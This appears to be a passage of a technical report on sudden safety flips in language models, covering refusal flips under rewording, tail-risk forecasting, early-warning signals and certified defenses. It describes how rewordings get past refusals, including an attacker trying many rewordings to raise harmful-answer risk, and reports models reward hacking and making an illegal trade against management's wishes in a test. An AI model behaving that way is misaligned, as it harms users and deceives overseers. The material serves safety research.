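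A region that ordinary users almost never reach can still be easy to find on purpose. The component that makes this decision normally takes less than a microsecond, but a test circuit built to find the instants that cause delays can make it hang for milliseconds.

A failed search also doesn't show that users are safe. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that an automated search can miss a behavior because it explores the wrong kind of input or gets stuck on a poor solution. For example, a program that only tries nonsense suffixes will miss a behavior that appears only after ten rounds of friendly persuasion.

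### Why a crossing must exist

Suppose a behavior has a probability of 1% with one prompt and 99% with another, and 20 single-word edits turn the first prompt into the second. The probability rises by 98 percentage points over the 20 edits, so at least one edit must raise it by 4.9 points or more. If every edit raises the log-odds by the same amount, about 0.46, the largest rise from one edit is 11 points. If a single edit causes the whole change, the rise is 98 points. The probability must therefore cross 50% at some point, but it doesn't have to cross steeply.

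Under greedy decoding, a model always gives the same response to the same prompt, so it can't shift gradually from refusing to answering as the prompt changes. Any prompt can be turned into any other by replacing, adding or deleting one word at a time. If the model refuses the first prompt and answers the last, at least one of these edits must flip the outcome. Every model that refuses some requests and grants others therefore has pairs of prompts that differ by one word and get opposite treatment. Some of these flips are justified, and others involve half-edited sentences that nobody would send.

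The continuous version of this argument is named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan. Two bales of hay sit at positions 0 and 1, and a donkey starts at one of them or somewhere in between. If it starts at a bale, it stays there. If its position at a later time t depends continuously on where it started, that position must take every value between 0 and 1 as the starting point moves from one bale to the other. So for any t, some range of starting points leaves the donkey between the bales. Lamport generalizes this into the principle that no device can always turn a continuous range of inputs into a discrete choice within a fixed time.

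The principle applies only when the input is continuous, the outcome depends continuously on it, each choice follows from some inputs, and there is a deadline. A rule such as "if undecided, go left" doesn't get around it, because the donkey must then decide whether it is undecided. Noise doesn't help either. Random vibrations stop anyone from deliberately balancing a ball on a knife edge, but they are as likely to keep a falling ball up as to knock it down. Removing the deadline or giving up the discrete choice does avoid the problem.

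The undecided range shrinks exponentially as the time allowed increases. If the donkey's distance from the midpoint grows by a factor of e every second, it reaches a bale within t seconds unless it starts within 0.5e^(−t) of the middle. That leaves one starting point in 22,000 undecided after 10 seconds and one in 485 million after 20. Well-designed circuits follow the same pattern, so engineers solve the problem by allowing slightly more time. For drivers who hesitate at a railroad crossing, Lamport says only that the chance of a collision is very small, and that nobody knows whether this means once in an eon or once a year.

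The principle does not apply to a language model because text is discrete. The decoder always picks a token on time, using a fixed rule to break exact ties, so a near-tie does not delay the answer, but a small change can flip it. The principle does apply when a machine such as a camera converts a physical signal into digital form.

### Refusals that cluster in a few prompts

Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, measured how often rewording a request flips a refusal in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now well out of date. Heverin took requests for harmful material that the models had refused and made 25 variants of each. Some variants, for example, gave the model a role, while others made the request hypothetical or changed how much detail it asked for.

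| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 65 | 66 |
| Variants tested | 1,625 | 1,649 |
| Variants that got full or partial compliance | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| Prompts with at least one such variant | 27.7% | 31.8% |
| The same share if all prompts were equally fragile | 67% | 74% |

The last row is calculated by assuming that flips are independent. If each of a prompt's 25 variants had an independent 4.37% chance of flipping GPT-4o's refusal, the chance of a prompt not flipping on any of them would be 0.9563^25, or 33%, so 67% of prompts would flip at least once. The measured shares are less than half as large for both models, which means the flips are concentrated in a minority of prompts. Those prompts flipped on about four variants in 25. The average flip rate of about 5% is too high for most prompts and about a third of the rate for the rest.

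Flips depended more on what the prompt asked for than on the type of rewording, which had only a small effect. Requests for threatening text flipped 16% of the time with GPT-4o and 24% with GPT-4.1, while requests for one category of malicious code never flipped.

Some of the flips may be justified, because two of the five kinds of rewording asked for a more general or conceptual answer, and a model that complies with a milder request has not necessarily failed. Heverin, the sole author, coded the answers by hand and reports no check by a second person. The study also didn't repeat identical prompts, so it has no baseline for how often answers flip by chance. This is a serious gap, because random sampling alone can produce flips at a similar rate. In *The Instability of Safety*, which used other models and prompts, a single run misclassified 7.6% of prompts even though their wording stayed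 the same.

The evidence for the clustering is stronger than the evidence for the rates, because sampling noise that affected all prompts equally would not produce clustering. But the sample was about 65 prompts, all written to get harmful material, so it provides little evidence about what ordinary users encounter.

### From a rate to a count

If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, a million queries produce one failure on average. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%, because some batches of a million contain none and others contain several.

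| Chance per query | Expected failures in a million queries | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 in a million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

With a billion queries, every expected count is a thousand times larger, so even the failure in the top row would happen about 100 times. These figures assume that queries are independent. If thousands of people copy the same prompt from a website, failures will come in bursts.

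Tests are usually much smaller than deployments. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test with a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but a deployment with ten billion would contain about a hundred.

The same average failure rate can also describe very different systems. A rate of one in a million could mean that one prompt in a million always fails, or that every prompt fails once in a million attempts. Ordinary users would see the same number of failures in both cases. An attacker would much prefer the first system, because a prompt that always fails can be reused once someone finds it. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the risk of individual prompts.

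### The risk of a single prompt

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models without any jailbreak. They compared one greedy answer per request with 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
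|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated grader decided which answers were harmful, and at this scale even a very accurate grader could create many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have produced a harmful answer. But the low figure for Olmo implies that the grader wrongly flagged at most about one Olmo refusal in 50,000. If it was as accurate with Qwen and the two Llama models, its mistakes cannot explain most of the increase for those models.

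Drawing ten thousand samples per request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of each model by weakening the internal direction associated with refusal, then sampled answers from that version. To correct for the change, they weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. The original model's risk is then 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000.

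The estimate becomes unreliable if a few answers carry very large weights. To prevent this, the researchers kept the two versions similar, for example by handing over to the original model after the first few tokens. Their estimates mostly agreed with the results of sampling 10,000 answers directly, but needed a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. They could not check their estimates of much smaller risks this way, because 10,000 samples will usually contain no example of a one-in-a-million event. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, and they tested it only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering.

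These estimates show steep changes that a pass-or-fail test would miss. The researchers had Grok-3, a model from xAI, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request, the most harmful rewording raised Phi-4's estimated risk from about one in a million to 19%. This is a shift of more than 12 units of log-odds, but the risk stayed below the 50% threshold.

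Picking the worst of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect of a typical rewording and favors estimates that are too high by chance. But the effect remained when the team took 100 of the requests and sampled 100 new answers to each one's original wording and 100 to its worst rewording. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4.

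They also used the estimates to predict the risk of new prompts. If a share F of the tested prompts have a risk no higher than some level, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds that level is 1 − F^n. With F at 99%, that is 63% for 100 new prompts. The predictions were accurate when the team used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the other 70%. But this was an easy test because the random split put versions of nearly every request in both groups. The formula also gives a zero chance that a new prompt will be riskier than the riskiest one tested, because F is 100% at that level.

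### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues address that problem by extrapolating from the riskiest prompts in a small test. They call the probability p that a prompt produces the behavior its elicitation probability, and they convert it into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of prompts above a high score falls along a nearly straight line:

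ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

S(ψ) is the share of prompts with a score above ψ, and a and b are constants. The Gumbel-tail method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is then

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

(The published version of this last formula has the wrong sign for b.)

As a simplified example, suppose a test finds that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.1%. From the first threshold to the second, −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. If the trend is a straight line on a log-log plot, each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by 0.75 again.

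| Riskiest prompt in | −ln p | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 2.91 | 5.4% | Forecast |
| 10 million | 2.19 | 11% | Forecast |

The tester in this example can make the forecast even if no tested prompt has produced the behavior, as long as they can read its probability from the model. But a small error in the test can lead to a much larger error in the forecast. If the one-in-1,000 figure had been 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for a million prompts would have been 15% instead of 5.4%.

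The same line forecasts three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. The behavior frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer when each prompt gets one reply, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over all the prompts, where p is a prompt's elicitation probability. Aggregate risk can be high even if no single prompt is very risky.

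Jones and colleagues tested the method with questions about 19 dangerous substances. A version of Claude without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts for each one. The researchers measured how likely two older Claude models and their base models were to respond with one specific harmful sentence, and used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude.

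The Gumbel-tail method's estimates of behavior frequency were off by an average of 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for the bell curve. It underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, while the bell curve did so in 72%. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

A smaller experiment came closer to real misuse. The researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. They tested only topics on which no prompt in an initial sample had more than a 50% probability of producing the keyword. When a prompt in the deployment set exceeded 50% but none in the test set had, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

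### When the forecast fails

Jones and colleagues simulated deployments up to a thousand times the size of the test. Their method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same source and that users don't adapt to the model's answers. Schwarzer and Niekum add that the method also requires the line to stay straight far beyond the tested prompts and the test to include the kinds of prompts that turn out to be riskiest.

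The second requirement can fail even when the test is a random sample. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of prompts were a particularly effective kind of attack. A random test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, but a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. A better forecasting method would not solve this, because results from the common prompts contain no information about the attacks.

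Forecasts also failed on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum used prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, that its creators had marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tested. In one example, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst case among 2,050, and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. They chose this example for its large error, but the forecast extrapolated by a factor of only eight.

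Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of prompts can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their riskiest members, so checking that test prompts resemble real ones overall is not enough. A bound on how much more common high-risk prompts are in deployment than in the test is more useful. Suppose that, for any high risk threshold, prompts above it are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test. A tester can then allow for the difference by forecasting for ten times as many queries.

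They also propose changing the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. Fine-tuning a small Qwen model for this purpose reduced the squared forecast error on new sets of toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2 while barely changing the model's ordinary answers. The training data must still include examples of the rare failures.

For ordinary use, the most representative prompts are past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. This gave better estimates of misbehavior after release than conversations selected for being adversarial. But past conversations can't show how people will use new abilities, and replaying them can't reliably detect very rare failures. If 100,000 replayed conversations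 contain no failure, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 100,000, or 30,000 failures in a billion conversations.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rarer events in stages. To find the chance of an extremely long answer, for example, they first find the length that 10% of prompts exceed, then generate more prompts above that length and repeat. If two stages each keep 10% of the prompts, and 30% of the final group reach the target length, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. The prompts come from random numbers that a program converts into tokens, so their distribution is exactly defined but does not resemble what users write. The estimates changed substantially when the researchers used a different model to convert the numbers, so a failure rate is hard to interpret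 without a description of the prompts behind it. The researchers warn against reading their estimates as rates in real use.

### Are these regions negligible?

One can reasonably argue that knife-edge regions hardly matter in practice. The argument that they exist sets no minimum on how often users reach them. All the prompts in Heverin's study asked for harmful material, yet about 70% never flipped. Most near-ties change only the wording of an answer, and many of the errors closest to a given prompt require text that nobody would write. Computer engineers accept some risk of failure from indecision, as long as other kinds of failure are much more likely. By that standard, a one-in-a-billion chance of an odd sentence is negligible however many people use the system.

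Rarity is much less reassuring when a single failure could do serious harm. If a model gives useful help with a weapon in one of every million requests for it, a billion such requests would produce about a thousand useful answers. To estimate the expected harm, a developer therefore has to multiply the failure rate by the number of relevant queries and the harm of each failure.

For a request like the one in the Phi-4 example, the ordinary failure rate greatly understates the risk from someone who is willing to rephrase it. Repeating the original request would take about 745,000 attempts for an even chance of a harmful answer, while using the worst rewording would take four. An attacker wouldn't know in advance which rewording worked, but could try all 25 of them four times each in 100 queries. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues do not cover this risk, because they assume that nobody changes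 the next prompt in response to the last refusal.

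## Whether a flip can be seen coming

A developer who knows how often a system fails can estimate how many flips to expect, but not which conversation will flip next. A tester can get a warning about a particular case in three ways. The first is to estimate how close the system is to its threshold, for instance from the probability of the other answer. The second is to watch for statistical signs that the system is losing stability, such as growing fluctuations. The third is to prove that no change below a stated size will flip the decision.

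A warning system can miss a flip or raise an alarm when no flip is coming. Its lead time also matters, because an alarm that arrives with the flip is too late to prevent it.

### Reading closeness from the outputs

A small margin is the most direct sign that a rewording might change an answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested this sign in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*. They fine-tuned MedGemma, a medical model, and asked it 861 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, along with about five rewordings of each. For 114 questions (13%), at least one rewording changed the answer. They ranked the questions by entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when Yes and No are equally likely. With only two options, entropy gives the same ranking as the margin. A randomly chosen question that flipped had higher entropy than a randomly chosen stable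 one 82% of the time, while chance would give 50%.

High entropy helps predict flips but misses many of them. Excluding rewordings that changed the meaning, 12.1% of questions flipped, or about 104. When the researchers set aside the fifth of questions with the highest entropy, 5.7% of the rest flipped. Treating high entropy as a warning would therefore have caught about 65 flips and missed 39, with 107 false alarms. Averaging ten passes through the model, with parts of it randomly switched off, was no better than a single pass at detecting wrong answers.

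Entropy can also identify flips well when the model is bad. Another model answered Yes to 90% of the questions, so it rarely flipped, and entropy picked out its few flips 95% of the time.

Ordinary typing errors show the same pattern. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed apostrophes or accents from French questions, or added typos, changing at most about 10% of the words. In all six models, flips from right to wrong were most common in the quarter of answers with the smallest original margins. But answers given with the same confidence could be less accurate on altered text. When Qwen3-14B was about 46% confident, it was right 51% of the time on clean text and 34% of the time on the more heavily altered text. An alarm level chosen on clean prompts may therefore be wrong for prompts with errors.

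Some commercial models don't provide output probabilities, so testers look for disagreement between answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) measures the share of questions for which rewordings produce at least two different answers. Repeating the same prompt at a temperature above zero also works, but only near the threshold. If the other answer has a 5% chance, 20 repeats will miss it 36% of the time. If it has a 0.1% chance, even 1,000 repeats will miss it 37% of the time. Repeats therefore can't distinguish a system at −7 on the log-odds scale from one at −12, but reading the probability directly can.

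A single measurement of a behavior's probability shows how far the system is from the threshold in log-odds, but not how many more examples it would take to get there, because the same probability can result from different amounts of evidence. Several measurements are more useful. In the earlier worked example, the log-odds were −6, −4.5 and −3 after 0, 1 and 4 examples. A tester who knew that the evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples could predict the switch at 16 examples while the behavior's probability was still only 4.7%. A tester who drew a straight line through the last two measurements would predict it too early, at 10 examples.

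### Reading internal activity

A model's internal activity may change before its text does, so a flip could be detected early with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something about the model from that activity. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that internal activity often revealed reward hacking, in which a model games its grading instead of doing the task, while the visible text still looked harmless. Wang and colleagues saw a feature linked to toxic characters strengthen before fine-tuning had produced any misaligned answers.

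The lead time can be very short. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) tries to predict, from the token just before, when a model will move to a new category of words. That gives a program enough time to intervene, but not a person. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) examines how far a model's final internal state could move before its next-token probabilities changed too much. This margin covers only one token, so it gives no advance warning of a change that builds up over many sentences.

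Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, tried to predict such slower changes. They recorded a language model's internal activity after each sentence and compressed it to 40 numbers. Their statistical model of this activity assumes that the language model is always in one of a few hidden regimes. Each regime has its own linear rule, plus random noise, for computing the next sentence's numbers from the current ones, and a table gives the probability of moving between regimes.

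The researchers tested it on about 3,000 chains of reasoning from Llama 2 70B and Gemma 7B, each about 50 sentences long. The chains covered 12 false claims, such as conspiracy theories and health myths, and some included misleading prompts at set points. After each sentence, the researchers asked the model whether the claim was true and recorded the probability it gave to "True". Most chains either stayed near 0 or moved sharply toward 1, so the researchers defined three regimes: factual, uncertain and misinformed. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether the model would end up favoring the false claim.

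| Method | Llama 2 70B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| One linear rule, no switching | 55% | 52% |
| Small recurrent neural network | 68% | 65% |
| Three switching regimes | 88% | 85% |

The paper's text gives a range of 62 to 78% for the simpler methods, which does not match its table, but the switching model does better either way. The result's value for early warning is less clear, because Carson and Reisizadeh do not report how many sentences the method needed before it could predict the outcome, or how its errors divided into misses and false alarms. If half the chains ended in a false belief, a method with 88% accuracy could have missed 24% of them. They also do not compare it with the simple rule of predicting a false belief whenever the prompts were misleading.

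The switching model transfers poorly to other language models. When fitted to Llama 2 on math problems, it explained 73% of the variation in Llama's next internal state on such problems and 65% on a different task, but only 48% for Mistral 7B on math. A developer would probably have to refit it for each new model.

The lead time is clearer in a 2026 successor, *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, by Harrasse, Lan and colleagues. They identified which regimes tended to go with wrong answers. They had models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters start four answers to each question and stopped each at 25% of its length limit. A program kept the most promising start, finished it, added fresh attempts and picked a final answer. This method beat a majority vote in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, with an average gain of 4.5 percentage points.

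The start of an answer therefore seems to contain some information about how it will end, but the evidence is modest. The largest gain, 12.5 points, came in a setting where the majority vote's accuracy had a standard deviation of 21.7 points. Some of the improvement may also have come from how the program chose among finished answers. And the method predicts mistakes, which can happen without an abrupt change in behavior.

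Johnson and Huo also propose their tipping formula as a real-time warning, though their tests mainly separated immediate tips from delayed ones.

### Slowing down near a fold

A system near a fold recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, which researchers call critical slowing down. The equation dx/dt = r + x − x³, which has a fold at r = 0.385, shows why. Let x* be the stable state and y a small displacement from it. At x*, the right-hand side is zero, so to a good approximation

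dy/dt = (1 − 3x*²)y = −ky, with k = 3x*² − 1.

The displacement shrinks as e^(−kt), so k is the recovery rate. At the fold, x* = −0.577, so 3x*² = 1 and k = 0.

Random noise constantly disturbs the system, so an observer can detect this slowing without deliberately pushing it. If, per unit of time, the noise adds s² to the variance of x and recovery removes 2k times the current variance, the variance settles at s²/(2k). As k falls toward zero, the variance grows without limit in this approximation. Successive readings also become more alike, because each disturbance lasts longer. The correlation between readings one unit of time apart, called the autocorrelation, is e^(−k).

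| r | Recovery rate k | Time to halve a displacement | Variance, relative to r = 0 | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 2.3 | 0.42 |
| 0.38 | 0.19 | 3.7 | 10.5 | 0.83 |
| 0.384 | 0.08 | 8.7 | 25 | 0.92 |

Most of the warning comes late. At r = 0.3, which is 78% of the way from zero to the fold, the variance has little more than doubled.

Variance can rise for many other reasons, such as noisier surroundings. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, therefore examines the shape of the rise. Close to a fold, k is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance, so the variance grows as one over that square root. The method fits a curve of this general form, V = a(u_c − u)^(−γ) + b, where u is the control variable and u_c is the estimated tipping point. It raises an alarm when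 the curve fits much better than a straight line at three settings in a row.

In simulations of seven setups, with 100 runs of each, the method raised an alarm before the tipping point in 93 to 100% of runs. It raised no false alarms in 200 runs of two systems without a tipping point (100 runs each), which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5%. One of these controls was fairly easy because its variance rose in a straight line, which is the alternative built into the method. Even so, a common older measure, which tracks only how consistently the variance rises, was higher for that control (0.87) than for any of the systems with a real tipping point (0.68 to 0.84).

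The method is much worse at locating the tipping point. Masuda counted an estimate as accurate if its error was at most a tenth of the distance from the starting setting to the true tipping point. Depending on the system, 21% to 91% of estimates met this standard, and early alarms tended to place the tipping point too early. Masuda did not apply the method to real data because there is limited evidence that variance diverges near real tipping points.

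### When the variance gives no warning

Masuda's simulations used up to 50 settings with 100 readings at each, more than most testers of an AI agent will have. With 100 independent readings, the standard error of a variance estimate is about 14%. But as the system slows down, the readings become less independent. At r = 0.38, 100 readings taken one unit of time apart give as much information about the variance as 19 independent ones, and the standard error rises to about 33%.

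The fluctuations also don't have time to grow, and so give no warning, if the control variable passes the fold before the system can respond. For example, pasting a long document into a conversation could move an agent from far below a threshold to far above it in one step.

Noise can also push a system into the other basin while the fold is still far away. The system's recovery rate need not change beforehand, so there may be no warning. When the basin boundary is close, the system may jump back and forth several times before it settles, which researchers call flickering. *Echoes Before Collapse* (Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch, 2025) compared flickering with a control in which the noise temporarily increased but the system came no closer to a fold. In most of the six simulated systems, a variance-based warning distinguished the two about as well as chance. A neural network trained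 on simulated flickering did much better, and it also detected flickering in three of five real records, which covered dormouse body temperatures and an ancient climate shift.

A hard threshold has no recovery rate. A credit score of 601 doesn't fluctuate more because the cutoff is 600. A language model given a fresh prompt each time has no recovery rate either, since it has no earlier state to return to. The variance of its yes-or-no answers does rise near the threshold, but only because the variance equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes. It goes from about 0.01 when p is 1% to 0.25 when p is 50%. A tester who mistook this rise for critical slowing down would wrongly infer a fold from a smooth crossover.

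Critical slowing down could occur in a system that carries its state forward, such as Jones's feedback loops, which have folds. Those loops contain no noise, so a tester would have to disturb them slightly and measure how long they take to recover.

### Warnings during training

Researchers have looked for similar signs before sudden changes during training. Hennick and Corlouer (2026) derived warning signs from statistical physics and studied them in four kinds of transition. But according to *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), they did not report how far ahead the signs appeared or how often they were false alarms.

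In Howe's study, thirty small language models, identical except for their random seeds, suddenly learned to copy repeated sequences in an artificial language after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. Copying is known to rely on an attention head that attends to the previous token, and this head forms earlier. An alarm triggered when the head reached a set strength gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the training steps needed for copying to appear. The alarm and the training loss predicted the order in which the models would learn to copy equally well, but the training loss gave a median warning of only 50 steps.

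To count false alarms, Howe also trained models that could never learn to copy, for example because their data contained no repetition. None of the first 15 set off the alarm. Howe then designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for a reason other than copying, and all 10 models that could not learn to copy set off the alarm. Howe eliminated these false alarms by requiring a slight improvement in copying in addition to the presence of the attention head.

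A general-purpose signal that needed no knowledge of the mechanism did worse. On a different task, it seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms when Howe tested it on new runs. This is discouraging for safety because nobody knows the precursor of most dangerous abilities. Large developers also usually train a model only once, so they have no failed copies for measuring false alarms.

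An early signal may not show whether the coming change is good or bad. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) tracks how far a network is from a theoretical bifurcation. In one test on an image model with a changed training setup, this measure differed clearly from its value in a normal run within 25 batches, while the loss did not. The early difference predicted better accuracy later.

### Guarantees from added noise

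Randomized smoothing replaces a prediction about flips with a proof that small ones can't happen. As *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, Cohen and colleagues introduced this form of guarantee for classifiers in 2019. Instead of classifying an image once, the system adds random noise to many copies, classifies each one and returns the most common label. The noise changes each pixel value independently, with standard deviation σ. If there are two classes and the winning one gets a share p of the votes, no change with an L2 length below

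R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. R is the certified radius. The formula, including Φ⁻¹, is the one Ford and colleagues applied to flat boundaries. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.326, or 1.16.

The formula gives only an estimate for an ordinary classifier, because the boundary may be curved. It gives a guarantee for the smoothed classifier, because no boundary shape can make the winning class lose votes faster than a flat one does as the image changes. In the example above, the winning class still has at least 91% of the votes after a change of length 0.5.

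In practice, the system has to estimate p from a finite number of votes and use a cautious lower bound. If all 1,000 votes agree, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, so R is at most 1.23 when σ is 0.5. With 100,000 unanimous votes, this maximum rises to only 1.91. More noise would increase the radius, but it would also make the images harder to classify. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the original label was correct.

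### Why the choice of distance matters

A certified radius of 1.16 is fairly large for a 32×32 color image, about five times the length of a one-step change (1/255) to every value. In a 224×224 image, the same one-step change has a length of 1.52, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, even though nobody would see the change. The guarantee usually doesn't cover a slight rotation or a sideways shift either, because these can change many pixels by large amounts.

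For text, researchers use random deletion instead of random noise, as *SMSR* (2026) describes. Suppose a safety filter sees only k randomly chosen tokens of an L-token prompt, judges whether the prompt is harmful, and repeats this many times. If an attacker replaces R tokens, the chance that a sample contains none of them is

P₀ = C(L − R, k)/C(L, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 100 tokens, samples of 10 and three replacements, P₀ is 73%. The attack can therefore change at most 27% of the votes, and a verdict with more than 77% of the votes is safe. Six replacements require 98%, and no majority is large enough to withstand seven. Even this limited guarantee requires a filter that can recognize a harmful request from a tenth of its words.

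*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) uses this approach for language models and gives no verdict when the votes are too close. But its printed condition for the guarantee is too weak, requiring only that p exceed 1 − P₀. In the example above, that threshold is 27%, so a verdict with 60% of the votes would qualify even though an attacker could reduce its share to 33%.

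A guarantee for six replaced tokens does not cover a 20-token suffix or a full paraphrase. It can also be too broad. Changing "How do I prevent a gas leak?" to "How do I cause a gas leak?" replaces one word, so a filter certified to label the first question "safe" must also label the second "safe". *SMSR* uses a different distance, the number of entries in an agent's memory that an attacker controls. These guarantees are not interchangeable, so a developer has to choose the distance that matches the expected change.

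### Three warnings on one invented case

Suppose an agent handles insurance claims and keeps 100 tokens of notes on each customer. In 50 of 1,000 conversations, its decision flips at the next turn. In 25 of these, evidence has built up gradually. In another 10, the notes have slowly approached a fold while the agent's stated confidence has stayed the same. In the last 15, the customer pastes in a document that changes 40 tokens of the notes. In the other 35, at most six tokens change.

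One alarm goes off when the other decision has a probability above 10%. It catches the 25 gradual flips. If it is wrong about stable cases as often as the X-ray screen was, it also raises about 133 false alarms. A second alarm, for accelerating variance, catches, say, eight of the 10 folds and raises 30 false alarms. It misses the other two folds because noise causes those flips early. A third alarm goes off when the system can't guarantee that its decision would survive changes to six tokens. Suppose that happens in 400 conversations, but in none of the 15 with a pasted document.

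| Alarm | Flips caught | Flips missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability above 10% | 25 | 25 | 133 | 16% |
| Accelerating variance | 8 | 42 | 30 | 21% |
| No guarantee for six tokens | 35 | 15 | 365 | 9% |

The false-alarm counts depend on the invented numbers, but some of the misses would be the same whatever numbers were used. A valid guarantee rules out every flip within its radius, so the third alarm must catch all 35 flips caused by small changes. None of the three alarms can catch the pasted documents in advance, because nothing about those conversations was unusual until the document arrived.

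### Which mechanisms allow a warning

A warning is possible only if something measurable changes before the decision does, or if someone can limit how large the next change will be.

| Mechanism | Possible warning | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence building up in a prompt | Log-odds that rise toward zero | The next message may add a lot of evidence at once |
| Near-tie between tokens | A small margin at that step | Almost no lead time, and most near-ties are harmless |
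| Fold in a loop or an agent with memory | Slower recovery and rising variance | Needs a slow approach and many readings |
| Chaos | Rapid growth of small differences | Reveals the sensitivity but not the eventual outcome |
| Fine-tuning | A known internal precursor | Few precursors are known |
| Adversarial input | A guarantee in the right distance | The attacker may use a different kind of change |

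Watching a model's outputs more closely can't always show whether fine-tuning will flip its behavior, because by the hair-trigger theorem, two models that give identical answers can behave differently after the same update. Flips caused by adversarial inputs are even harder to anticipate, because an attacker can prepare the input elsewhere and send it only once, so there is no warning earlier in the conversation.

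## How safety tests should probe for sudden flips

Users can paste in documents that no alarm can give advance notice of, so a developer has to find out before release how the system would respond. Most safety tests reveal little about this because they use one wording for each question and report the average share of bad answers. That measures the height of the response curve at one point, but not how steep the curve is or how far that point is from the threshold.

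### One dilemma, many violation rates

In a test that Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn published in 2024, a language model manages a struggling firm's stock portfolio. A colleague passes on a tip about a secret merger and mentions that management would disapprove of trading on it. The violation rate is the share of runs in which the model makes the illegal trade anyway.

Researchers later gave seven models the original scenario and 36 altered versions, with 300 runs of each at a temperature of 0.7. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B never made the trade. The other four often did, and small alterations had large effects. For Llama 3.3 70B, the frequency of the trade depended heavily on the firm's name.

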